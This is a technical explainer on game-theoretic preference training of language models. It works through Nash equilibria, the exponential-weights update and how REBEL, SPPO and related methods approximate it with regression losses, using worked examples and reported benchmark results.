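# Turning Nash-seeking policy updates into regression and contrastive losses

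## The preference game and the update that cannot be computed

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons between answers. A person, or another model standing in for a person, picks the better of two answers to the same question, and training makes answers like the winner more probable. This normally happens after the model has learned to predict text and to imitate good answers. Most methods assume that each answer has a hidden quality score and that the judgements are noisy readings of it. A smaller family of methods, most of them from 2024, does without the score. These methods treat training as a game between two copies of the model, in which a copy earns a point whenever the judge prefers its answer. The goal is a model that no opponent beats more than half the time.

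Game theory has an old, one-line rule for finding such a model, but nobody can carry it out on a real language model because one step requires summing over every text the model could write. REBEL, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), online IPO and Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) each replace the rule with an ordinary training loss.

### Scores, and preferences that no score fits

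A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. This distribution is called a *policy*, π. The theory treats each prompt separately, so the formulas below leave out x. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the probability of any given response is easy to compute.

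The judge, called the *preference oracle*, can be a person, a model trained on human comparisons, or a general-purpose model prompted to pick the better answer. P(y ≻ y') is the probability that the oracle prefers response y to response y'. P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) add up to 1, so a response compared with itself gets 1/2.

The usual assumption about P is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a reward r(y) and sets

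P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits r to a set of comparisons and then seeks the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty τ·KL(π‖π_ref). Here π_ref is the *reference model*, normally the model as it stood before preference training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The best policy is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/τ), and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used that fact to skip the reward model altogether. For a pair in which the oracle preferred y_w to y_l, their DPO loss is

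−log σ( τ·log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − τ·log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ).

Minimising the loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. The constant that makes the best policy's probabilities add to one does not appear in the loss, because it cancels when two responses are compared. (The paper writes β for τ.)

DPO has no separate reward model, but it still assumes that a reward exists. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give a small example where none does. Three annotators rank three answers, from best to worst, as 3, 1, 2; 2, 3, 1; and 1, 2, 3. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. No reward can match all three majority preferences, because it would have to score answer 1 above itself.

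Whether the game is worth the trouble depends partly on how often this happens. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no such loop, known as a Condorcet cycle. It also proves that when at least three annotators each draw a ranking from a standard random model, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. However, one cycle among thousands of responses may not involve any that the model is likely to write.

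*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measured cyclic preferences in AI judges directly. It found them in GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model since superseded several times, in all four settings it tested. The cycles generally became more common as the compared models came closer in quality, and training a model against itself compares responses that are similarly close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo gave cyclic verdicts more often, which the study attributes to bias affecting its verdicts when it cannot tell the answers apart. So some of the cycles that a game-based method accommodates may come from defects in the judge rather than from disagreement among people.

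### The game and its equilibrium

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed learning P directly and treating it as the payoff of a game. Each of two players picks a policy. The first player's payoff, P(π ≻ π'), is the average of P(y ≻ y') when y comes from π and y' from π', and the second player's is 1 − P(π ≻ π'). A *Nash policy* maximizes its worst-case win rate. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists, and because the players are interchangeable, its worst-case win rate is exactly 1/2. Social choice theorists call this policy the minimax winner or von Neumann winner.

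For the three annotators above, the Nash policy gives each answer probability one third. If a majority prefers one response to every other, the Nash policy always produces that response, and Liu and colleagues showed that it mixes several responses exactly when no such response exists. Munos and colleagues consider this mixing an advantage. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size disagree in a cycle. The policy with the highest reward always gives the same answer and switches entirely to another when the group sizes change slightly, whereas the Nash policy keeps each answer's probability near one third.

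Most later work adds a penalty for leaving the reference model. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey, write the payoff as

J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − τ·KL(π₁‖π_ref) + τ·KL(π₂‖π_ref).

The penalty, with coefficient τ, limits the damage from the oracle's errors by keeping the policy close to the reference model, where an oracle trained on that model's responses is most reliable. It also makes the equilibrium unique, as Munos and colleagues proved. However, the penalised equilibrium is only approximately guaranteed to win at least half the time. By the formula, a rival π can beat it, but π's win rate can exceed one half by at most τ times how much further π diverges from π_ref than the equilibrium does. Chen (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, objects to this bias relative to the original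 game.

The *duality gap* measures how far a policy π is from equilibrium. It equals the highest payoff any opponent can get against π minus the lowest payoff π can get against any opponent, and it is zero only at equilibrium.

### The target update

Let w_t(y) be the *expected win rate* of response y at iteration t, meaning the average of P(y ≻ y') over fresh responses y' from the current policy π_t. The *target update* is

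π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y)·exp(w_t(y)/η) / Z_t, with Z_t = Σ_y π_t(y)·exp(w_t(y)/η).

The update raises the probability of responses that beat the current policy and lowers the probability of the others. The *normalising constant* Z_t makes the new probabilities add to one. The update divides the win rate by the step coefficient η, so a larger η means a smaller step.

This rule is also called Hedge, exponential or multiplicative weights, mirror descent with a KL term and, for problems with many successive decisions, soft policy iteration. Papers also differ in how they use η. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) and *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divide by η, as above. Munos and colleagues multiply by it, as does *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), so their η is 1/η here.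 *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) also multiplies by η but scores preferences from −1 to 1, so its η is 1/(2η) here.

When preferences are cyclic, repeatedly switching to the policy that most often beats the current one never settles. If the current policy always answers A, the best reply is to always answer C, the best reply to that is B, and the best reply to B is A again. The target update is a damped version of this switching. Rosset and colleagues note that it is the exact maximiser of P(π ≻ π_t) − η·KL(π‖π_t), the win rate against the current policy minus a penalty for moving away from it.

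The standard argument that repeated damped steps approach equilibrium is short. Take the logarithm of the update and add up T rounds. For any fixed response y,

log π_{T+1}(y) − log π₁(y) = (1/η)·Σ_t w_t(y) − Σ_t log Z_t.

No probability exceeds one, so the left side is at most log(1/π₁(y)). And log Z_t cannot be much above 1/(2η), because a policy playing against itself wins exactly half the time on average; Hoeffding's inequality caps the excess at 1/(8η²). Rearranging gives

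average of w_t(y) over the T rounds ≤ 1/2 + 1/(8η) + η·log(1/π₁(y))/T.

The left side is the win rate of y against an even mixture of all T policies. If η grows like the square root of T, both extra terms vanish as T increases, and in the limit no response beats the mixture more than half the time, so no policy does either. For a long text, log(1/π₁(y)) can be in the hundreds, so the bound is not very informative after only a few rounds.

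Game solvers traditionally train two players against each other, which is unstable with neural networks and requires keeping two models in memory. In a symmetric game, one copy is enough, because two copies that start out equal face mirrored payoffs and always make the same moves. Swamy and colleagues proved the general version, for any learning rule whose average shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight goes to zero.

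The guarantee applies to the average of the policies. Munos and colleagues point out that the latest policy may circle the equilibrium without converging. Some variants fix this, and some of those rely on the penalty.

### One step by hand

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the current policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The oracle's preferences form a cycle: P(A ≻ B) = 0.9, P(B ≻ C) = 0.8 and P(C ≻ A) = 0.7. No Bradley-Terry reward can fit all three. The first two preferences are odds of 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, so a reward that matched them would imply odds of 36 to 1 for A over C. That is a probability of 0.973, but the oracle's is 0.3.

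A's opponent is another A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2, so A's expected win rate is 0.5·0.5 + 0.3·0.9 + 0.2·0.3 = 0.58. The same calculation gives 0.36 for B and 0.51 for C. The average of the three win rates, weighted by the current probabilities, is exactly 0.5. With η = 0.5, Z is about 2.766 and log Z is about 1.017. The *log-ratio* in the table is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, which equals w/η − log Z.

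| Response | Current probability | Expected win rate w | w/η | Log-ratio | Next probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 0.143 | 0.577 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.72 | −0.297 | 0.223 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.003 | 0.201 |

C wins slightly more than half its comparisons and yet barely moves, because log Z is a little above 1/(2η), which is 1 here.

The Nash policy for these preferences gives A one third, B two ninths and C four ninths. The new policy beats the old one 51.7% of the time and reduces the duality gap from 0.16 to about 0.10, but it also moves A further above its equilibrium share. One more step raises the gap to about 0.16 again, because A is then so common that C, which beats A, wins 58% of its comparisons. This is the start of the circling that explains why the guarantee is about averages.

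### What stands in the way

With three responses all of this takes a minute on paper. With a language model it fails in three places.

Z_t is a sum over all possible texts. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^510 possible sequences of 100 tokens. Z_t is also an average over responses from π_t, so we can estimate it by sampling, but we then need a win rate for each sample.

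The win rate w_t(y) is also an expectation, so it has to be estimated by drawing rival responses and submitting the pairs to the oracle, which often returns only a yes or a no. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) makes this its main criticism of optimisation-style treatments of the game, stressing that the payoff is revealed only through costly queries. In the example, telling A's 0.58 from C's 0.51 with reasonable confidence (a difference of two standard errors) would take about 400 yes-or-no comparisons per response for a single prompt.

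Even when both numbers are known, we cannot set each response's probability separately, because the same network parameters determine the probabilities of all responses to all prompts. Raising the probability of one response shifts the probabilities of others that nobody has scored. Training can only fit the network to the target on the responses it has sampled. The proof above assumes exact updates, so its bound does not include the fitting error from each round.

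### The first attempts, and what they cost

Reinforcement learning can avoid computing the sum. The target update maximises the average of w_t(y) − η·log(π(y)/π_t(y)) over responses y drawn from π, and this objective does not contain Z_t. A policy-gradient method samples a response from the model in training, computes the value being averaged for that response, uses it to adjust the parameters so that the response becomes more or less likely, and samples again.

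Swamy and colleagues took this route with SPO (also "Self-Play Preference Optimization", but a different method from SPPO). The practical version keeps a queue of 10 to 100 recent behaviours and trains a standard algorithm such as PPO or SAC, using the win rate against the queue as the reward. On a three-option problem with cyclic preferences, it found the Nash policy almost exactly, while a baseline with a learned reward typically ended up far from it, near a single option. With noisy verdicts, SPO did noticeably worse than the baseline on some tasks because it has no learned model to average out the noise. All the experiments were on small discrete problems and simulated control tasks. The paper left language models to future work, and the queue does not carry over to them because every prompt needs its own comparisons. *REBEL* (2024) applies the same reduction to language models, treating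 the win rate as a reward that changes from one iteration to the next.

Nash-MD, the method of Munos and colleagues, targets the penalised game. It first mixes the current policy with the reference model, giving a policy proportional to π_t(y)^(1−τ/η)·π_ref(y)^(τ/η). It then applies the exponential update to this mixture, using the mixture as the opponent too. With exact updates the latest policy converges, so there is no need to store old ones. But the mixture has its own normalising constant, and Wu and colleagues note that in practice the mixture is sampled approximately, one token at a time.

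The version for neural networks is again a policy gradient. It draws y from the model and y' from the mixture, and weights the change to y by P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). A parameter β sets the opponent, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes its two extremes as pure self-play (β = 0) and a fixed opponent (β = 1). On a summarisation task with Google's PaLM 2 as judge, Munos and colleagues found that the model trained with β = 0.125 beat an RLHF baseline in 59.8% of comparisons, compared with 48.9% for pure self-play and 14.8% for training against the fixed reference model. They warn against reading this as a ranking of the Nash approach and RLHF, since the two used different learned judges and they had not tuned the settings carefully.

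Rosset and colleagues describe the drawbacks of policy gradients. The samples must come from the current model, so generation continues throughout training. Dropping Z_t also leaves the gradient estimates noisy. The noise is usually reduced with a baseline, a running estimate of the typical reward, which itself needs fresh samples. (Nash-MD uses the constant 1/2 instead.) In a game the reward changes along with the policy, so the policy, baseline and reward must all change together, which makes tuning delicate and training unstable. Wu and colleagues add that PPO and SAC already take considerable effort to run stably on large language models.

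Working with the log-ratios in the table could take less computation. The target update determines the target value of each log-ratio, so one can sample a batch of responses once per round, estimate their win rates, and fit the network's log-ratios to the target values by regression. Every target value still includes the unknown log Z_t, but this term is the same for all responses to a prompt.

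## Cancelling the normalising constant by comparing two responses

In logarithms, the target update sets the log-ratio of a response y to w_t(y)/η − log Z_t. The log-ratio of a second response y' to the same prompt ends in the same term, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

log[π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)] − log[π_{t+1}(y')/π_t(y')] = (w_t(y) − w_t(y'))/η.

In the worked example, η is 0.5, and the log-ratios of A and B are 0.143 and −0.297, which differ by 0.44. The expected win rates of A and B are 0.58 and 0.36, and dividing their difference, 0.22, by η also gives 0.44.

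The subtraction loses no information, because if a policy satisfies this equation for every pair, its log-ratios can differ from w_t/η only by a constant that all responses share. Since the policy's probabilities add to one, that constant must be −log Z_t. In the example, A's log-ratio must exceed B's by 0.44 and C's by 0.14, so the new probabilities are proportional to 0.5, 0.3·e^(−0.44) and 0.2·e^(−0.14), or 0.5, 0.193 and 0.174. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.577, 0.223 and 0.201, as in the table. A language model does this last step automatically, because it normalises over its vocabulary at each token.

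### REBEL

DPO relies on the same cancellation but learns only which of two responses won. *REBEL* (short for "regression to relative reward based RL") also uses the size of the difference. The basic version assumes an ordinary reward r(y), and its loss for a pair of responses is

( η·log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − η·log[π(y')/π_t(y')] − [r(y) − r(y')] )².

(The paper divides the log-ratios by η where this formula multiplies them, so its η is 1/η here.) Each iteration has three steps:

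1. Draw a batch of prompts. For each, sample one response y from the current policy π_t and another, y', from a base distribution μ, which can be π_t again or a fixed dataset.
2. Score both responses and record their probabilities under π_t.
3. Starting from π_t, adjust the network by gradient descent to reduce the total loss over the batch. The result is π_{t+1}.

PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF, keeps four large models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value network that predicts the typical reward. It also clips updates that change a response's probability too much. REBEL needs neither the value network nor the clipping. In most of the language experiments, the reward r includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so computing r still requires the reference model.

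At the start of step 3, both log-ratios are zero, and the gradient step raises the log-probability of y and lowers that of y' in proportion to r(y) − r(y'). This is a policy-gradient step with r(y') as the baseline. The update shrinks as the log-ratios approach their targets and reverses if they overshoot. A plain policy gradient applied repeatedly to the same samples has no such stopping point.

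*REBEL* also connects the regression to the natural policy gradient, an older method with strong convergence guarantees. The natural gradient limits how far the distribution over responses moves, rather than how far the parameters move as in ordinary gradient descent. This requires inverting the Fisher information matrix, which has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it has 10^18 entries. If log π in the loss is replaced with its linear approximation around the current parameters, the problem becomes ordinary linear regression, and solving it exactly (one step of the Gauss-Newton algorithm) gives a natural-gradient step. REBEL instead runs a standard optimiser on the original loss and never forms the matrix. The equivalence holds only for the linearised problem, so it does not describe exactly what the optimiser finds after several passes over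 a batch.

### From a small regression error to a good policy

If the network fitted every possible pair exactly, REBEL would carry out the target update exactly. Training cannot promise that for responses it has never sampled. The main theorem in *REBEL* assumes only that at each of T iterations the expected loss, over pairs drawn the same way as the training pairs, is at most ε. With a suitable η, at least one of the resulting policies then has an average reward within

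2A·√(log|Y|/T) + √(10·C·ε)

of any comparison policy π*. Here |Y| is the number of possible responses, A bounds how far the fitted rewards stray from their average under the current policy, and C is the largest value of π*(y)/μ(y).

The first term comes from the same argument as the bound on repeated damped steps, and it assumes a uniform starting policy. If the starting policy is instead a pretrained model π_0, the proof still holds with log|Y| replaced by KL(π*‖π_0), which is far smaller when π* resembles π_0.

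The second term arises because the model is fitted on one distribution and judged on another. If π* gives some response 100 times the probability that μ does, an error on that response can count 100 times as much under π* as it does in the training loss. The theorem therefore shows that REBEL can compete with policies its data cover. π_t covers a policy one exact target update away well, because win rates lie between 0 and 1 and average 1/2, so the update multiplies no probability by more than e^(1/(2η)), about 2.7 when η is 0.5. For a policy that produces quite different answers, C can be too large for the bound to be informative.

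One response in each pair must come from the current policy, or from a distribution that covers it, because the proof compares every reward with the average reward under the current policy. As evidence that ε can be small, *REBEL* reports that the regression error stayed fairly low throughout a summarisation run with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, where rewards mostly lay between −10 and 10.

### When the choice of samples matters

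The target update makes the squared error zero for every pair, so it minimises the total error however often each pair appears. If the pairs cover all the responses, it is the only minimiser, because no other policy matches every difference. Noisy scores do not change the minimiser on average, because a squared loss is smallest at the mean of the noisy values.

Rosset and colleagues make the same point about their own pairwise loss, but add that the choice of samples affects how many are needed. A policy gradient, by contrast, can use another policy's samples only after reweighting them by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, and that ratio can become very large.

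The argument requires that some setting of the network's parameters produce the target. When none does, every setting leaves some error, and how often each pair appears in the data determines which errors count most. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example of this with DPO. Three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the current policy is uniform. The model has one parameter, θ, which multiplies the weight of the first response by e^θ and that of the second by e^(−θ) and leaves the third unchanged. If comparisons of the first and third responses dominate the data, DPO chooses a positive θ. This lowers the probability of the second response, which is the best, and the average reward falls below its starting value, even with unlimited and perfectly labelled data.

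The squared loss fails in the same way. Comparing the first and third responses pulls θ towards 1/η, comparing the first and second pulls it towards −1/(2η), and comparing the second and third pulls it towards −2/η. The θ that minimises the loss is positive, and therefore harmful, whenever comparisons of the first and third responses make up more than two thirds of the data. With equal numbers of each comparison, θ is −1/(2η) and the average reward rises.

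Sampling both responses from this uniform policy would produce equal numbers. More generally, when both responses come from the current policy, the linearised regression is a natural-gradient step on the average reward, and a small enough step cannot reduce that reward. When the network cannot reach its target, on-policy sampling therefore gives some protection against lowering the average reward, while a fixed dataset gives none.

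Researchers disagree about how much this matters for large models. Gopalan and colleagues argue that a network with far fewer parameters than there are prompt-response combinations will typically fail to match the target. *REBEL* predicts that Transformers will be flexible enough to fit reward differences well. Both can be right, since a network may fit the sampled pairs closely and still generalise to unsampled responses in a way that depends on which pairs it was trained on.

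### Win rates in place of rewards

When *REBEL* uses the expected win rate w_t(y) as the reward, the loss needs a third response y'', drawn from the current policy, and regresses onto P(y ≻ y'') − P(y' ≻ y''). (The paper rescales preferences to run from −1 to 1, which changes only the meaning of η.)

For the pair A and B in the worked example, the regression target is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 if the third response is another A, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if it is B, and 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 if it is C. Weighted by the current probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, these targets average 0.22, which is the difference between A's and B's expected win rates. The regression averages over opponents, so each pair needs only a single third response. If the oracle answers only yes or no, two noisy answers can replace the two probabilities.

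The guarantee is considerably weaker here. *REBEL* proves that an even mixture of the T policies has a duality gap of order √(1/T) + √(Cε), but C is now the largest ratio between any policy's probability for a response and μ's. Because a Nash policy has to withstand every opponent, including one that always writes the response least likely under μ, C is at least as large as the number of possible responses. With 10^510 of those, ε would have to be below 10^(−510) for the bound to be informative. *REBEL* conjectures, but does not prove, that a game requires such broad coverage.

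### The experiments

All of REBEL's published experiments use a reward model, so they test the regression but not the game. The largest comparison is on summarising Reddit posts, using three sizes of EleutherAI's open Pythia models. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones on 600 test posts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, averaged over three training runs, except that the PPO figure at 6.9 billion parameters comes from earlier work. The other methods all start from the supervised model.

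| Parameters | Supervised | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 24.9 | 42.7 | 47.2 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 28.2 | 53.7 | 63.1 | 67.4 | 70.2 |
| 6.9 billion | 45.2 | 68.4 | – | 77.6 | 78.1 |

Iterative DPO is the most informative baseline because it samples from the current policy and uses the same reward model but keeps only the sign of each reward difference. REBEL beat it by 7 to 8 points. REBEL's lead over PPO was smaller, and it moved further from the starting model than PPO did. At the largest model size, REBEL led PPO by half a point, which is well within the variation between runs. RLOO, a simpler policy-gradient method that samples four responses per prompt, scored 77.9% at that size. At 2.8 billion parameters, REBEL ran faster and used less memory than both PPO and four-sample RLOO.

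REBEL was sensitive to the step coefficient. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, η = 1 gave the 70.2% in the table, but η = 0.5 gave 62.5% and η ≈ 1.4 gave 59.9%, both below iterative DPO.

The chat results are more mixed. Starting from OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, REBEL scored 8.06 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of 10. APA, another regression method, scored 7.43 with the same starting model and reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with GPT-4-Turbo's, REBEL had a higher length-controlled win rate than APA (17.3% against 14.7%) but a lower raw win rate (12.8% against 14.2%).

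A second chat experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model wrote five responses to every prompt in a large dataset, and a reward model selected the best and the worst as a pair. REBEL and DPO trained on the same pairs in the first round, after which REBEL had the higher length-controlled win rate (48.3% against 44.9%). Their raw win rates were almost equal (41.8% and 41.6%), as were their scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts (34.5 and 34.0). Two more rounds of REBEL raised its length-controlled rate to about 50% but lowered its Arena-Hard score to 30.0. The paper suggests that overfitting to the prompts may explain the drop.

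The settings for that run also make it a poor test of the regression. In the convention used here, η was 10^(−6) in the first round, 10^(−4) in the second and 10^(−2) in the third. At 10^(−6), a reward difference of 0.01 requires a log-ratio difference of 10,000, which a single pass over the data will not approach. The log-ratio terms in the loss are then negligible, and training pushes the two responses in each pair apart in proportion to their reward difference until the pass ends.

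REBEL also works outside language. *REBEL* used the method to fine-tune an image generator on 45 animal prompts, with a reward model that predicts how attractive people will find a picture. The reward rose faster than with a PPO-style baseline at first and ended at a similar level.

### Later work on the same regression

*Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) extends REBEL to conversations. Its method, REFUEL, picks a random turn, samples two replies there and uses the current policy to continue both conversations to the end. It then regresses the difference between the two replies' log-ratios onto the difference between the final rewards.

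*GVPO* (Zhang, Hong et al., 2025) compares a whole group of responses at once. It subtracts the group's average from each log-ratio and from each reward, which removes log Z in the same way. This is still a form of pairwise regression, because the squared deviations of k numbers from their mean sum to 1/k times the total of the squared differences over all pairs. The paper proves that the target is the unique minimiser for any sampling distribution that covers the earlier policy's responses. Consistent with this, accuracy held up when the training data included some old responses.

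With five responses per prompt on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, GVPO scored 83.8% on the MATH500 benchmark, while GRPO, a popular policy-gradient method that also compares responses within a group, scored 80.0%. Over ten runs with a smaller model, the gap shrank to about one point (77.4% against 76.3%), which is roughly the size of the variation between runs. When Zhang, Hong and colleagues removed all the terms that pull the log-ratios back towards their targets, leaving only the reward-driven part of the update, training diverged after about a tenth of the steps. REBEL's Llama-3 run came close to this setting in its first round without collapsing, though that round was only one pass over its data.

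The follow-up, *GVPO++* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), shows that if the regression restarts from its own latest policy n times with a fixed reward, it produces the best policy under a weaker penalty for leaving the first model, 1/n as strong as the penalty in each step. Small steps therefore do not keep the policy near the first model for long.

Comparing two responses takes more memory, since both have to be held during an update. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on REBEL, measured this in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, REBEL finished in 14.7 hours, compared with about 20 for PPO and GRPO, and was at least as accurate as both on four benchmarks. But it used 99% of the available memory, and ran out with a context of 16,384 tokens. Their alternative,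 A*-PO, samples eight responses per prompt from the reference model before training and uses them to estimate the constant. It then regresses on single responses, and it took 11.0 hours and 77% of the memory for similar accuracy. One estimate is enough because the reward and the reference model never change. In the preference game, the win rates and the current policy change every round, so the constant would have to be estimated again each time.

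Single-response regression is also more sensitive to a wrong constant. Brantley and colleagues estimate the constant with a coefficient of 0.5 but use 0.001 in the regression. For a problem that the model solves half the time, the regression target for every correct answer is then about e^283 times its current probability. No distribution can meet that target, because correct answers already hold half the probability, so the minimiser again depends on the samples. Pairwise differences avoid the problem, because for any set of rewards there is a distribution with exactly the required differences. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) studies the mismatch between the two coefficients and finds that the target policy of these losses depends sensitively on how the rewards are centred. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces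 Implicit Regularization* (2026) analyses another shortcut, which replaces the constant with the average reward.

These methods have become attractive for large-scale training mainly because they leave the choice of samples free. At that scale, the machines that generate text often run an older copy of the model. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) trains directly on these outdated samples without reweighting them, on the grounds that the loss has a unique minimiser. *KARL* (2026) used the same method to train large mixture-of-experts agents, which activate only part of the network for each token. Training was stable without the corrections that GRPO had needed on such models in earlier work. These successors all regress onto a fixed reward, such as whether an answer is correct, so they support the regression as a training method but do not test it with win rates.

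## Replacing the normalising constant with a fixed number

Regression on single responses needs a value for log Z_t. In SPPO, Wu and colleagues replace this term with 1/(2η) for every prompt and round, rather than cancelling or estimating it. The replacement is very accurate when each round takes a small step, but far off at the step size they used in their experiments.

### The loss

SPPO fits the network to the target update one response at a time. For a response y drawn from the current policy π_t, the exact version of the loss is

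( log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − [w_t(y)/η − log Z_t] )².

Putting 1/(2η) in place of log Z_t gives the loss that SPPO minimises in practice:

( log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − [w_t(y) − 1/2]/η )².

A response that ties with the current policy now has a target of zero, so its probability should stay as it is. Responses that win more than half the time should gain probability, and the others should lose it. Each iteration has four steps:

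1. Sample K responses to each prompt from π_t. The experiments used K = 5.
2. Query the oracle on every pair of these responses, and average the results to estimate each response's win rate.
3. Choose the responses to train on. The experiments kept the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring.
4. Starting from π_t, reduce the loss by gradient descent. The result is π_{t+1}.

Wu and colleagues avoided a pairwise loss because it controls only the gap between two log-ratios, and the gap can widen while the preferred response gains nothing. An identity shows what the single-response loss adds. Let s and s' be the log-ratios of two responses to one prompt, and t and t' their targets. Then

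(s − t)² + (s' − t')² = ½·[(s − s') − (t − t')]² + ½·[(s + s') − (t + t')]².

The difference term is REBEL's regression onto the gap in win rates, and the constant cancels out of it. The sum term sets the overall level of the two log-ratios and depends on the constant. An error in the constant therefore shifts both responses' targets by the same amount, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

### Where the number comes from

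An appendix to the SPPO paper works out log Z for two imaginary oracles. For one of them, a fair coin decides in advance which of any two responses the oracle will always prefer. With K equally likely responses, each one wins about half its comparisons, and as K grows log Z approaches 1/(2η). The other oracle ranks all responses in a strict order and always prefers the higher one. The win rates then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and log Z approaches

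log( η·(e^(1/η) − 1) ).

This is about 0.54/η when 1/η is 1 and 0.99/η when 1/η is 1,000. Wu and colleagues chose the coin-flip value because intransitive preferences were part of their motivation. They suggest that tuning the constant could improve results on a given dataset.

The coin-flip oracle is an odd model of a judge worth learning from, since in the limit no response is better than any other. But the two cases are more useful than the appendix suggests, because their values of log Z bound those of every other case. The win rates average 1/2, and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so log Z is never below 1/(2η).

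For the upper limit, take any group of responses with total probability m. On average they win half their comparisons with one another and at most all their comparisons with the rest, so their average win rate is at most m/2 + (1 − m) = 1 − m/2. Under a strict ranking, the top responses reach this limit for every m. No oracle can spread the win rates more widely than a strict ranking does, so none gives a larger log Z.

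SPPO's constant is therefore the smallest value that log Z can take, and it is correct only when every response wins exactly half the time against the current policy. That policy is then a Nash policy, because no response beats it more than half the time. The approximation is worst when the oracle ranks responses clearly and the policy still has a lot to learn from that ranking.

### How far off it is

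For small steps, the error depends on how much the win rates vary. Expanding log Z in powers of 1/η gives

log Z_t ≈ 1/(2η) + Var(w_t)/(2η²),

where Var(w_t) is the variance of the win rate over responses from π_t. A strict ranking has the largest possible variance, 1/12, and the full error never exceeds 1/(24η²).

In the worked example, the win rates of A, B and C differ from 1/2 by 0.08, −0.14 and 0.01. The average of the squared differences, weighted by the current probabilities, is 0.0091. At 1/η = 2 the formula gives an error of 0.018. The actual error is 0.017, because log Z is 1.017 and the constant is 1.

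The SPPO experiments used 1/η = 1,000. At this value, response A contributes almost all of the sum, so Z is almost exactly 0.5·e^580 and log Z is about 579.3. The constant that replaces log Z is 500, which gives an error of about 79.3. The expansion is useless here because it predicts an error of 4,550. The table compares the target log-ratios.

| Response | Exact, 1/η = 2 | With constant, 1/η = 2 | Exact, 1/η = 1,000 | With constant, 1/η = 1,000 |
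|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.143 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 80 |
| B | −0.297 | −0.28 | −219 | −140 |
| C | 0.003 | 0.02 | −69 | 10 |

At the larger value, C's target changes sign. The exact update nearly eliminates C, whereas the target computed with the constant would multiply its probability by e^10, or about 22,000. A's target of 80 is also impossible, because A already has half the probability and can at most double it, which is a log-ratio of 0.69.

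### The constant as a baseline

Wu and colleagues argue that the constant does not have to be exact, because it acts as a baseline in a policy gradient. A policy-gradient step moves the parameters along the average of

[ w_t(y) − η·log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − b ]·∇log π(y),

where ∇log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest, and b is the baseline. The gradient of the squared loss has the same form, with b = η·log Z_t in the exact version and b = 1/2 in the practical one. Reinforcement learning has a name for η·log Z_t, the *soft value*. It is the highest win rate against π_t that any policy can reach after subtracting the penalty η·KL(π‖π_t). The SPPO paper calls it the best possible baseline and treats 1/2 as a good approximation to it. A different baseline would change only the amount of noise.

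This is true as long as the samples come from the policy being updated. Probabilities always add up to one, so the average of ∇log π(y) over responses from π is zero, and b has no effect on the expected step. Nash-MD's gradient, which *RSPO* (2025) restates as one case of a broader family of self-play updates, also subtracts 1/2 and meets this condition. SPPO meets it only at the first update, because it samples once from π_t and then makes roughly 300 updates on those responses. After that, π differs from π_t, the average of ∇log π(y) over the old samples points back towards π_t, and the choice of b changes where training ends up.

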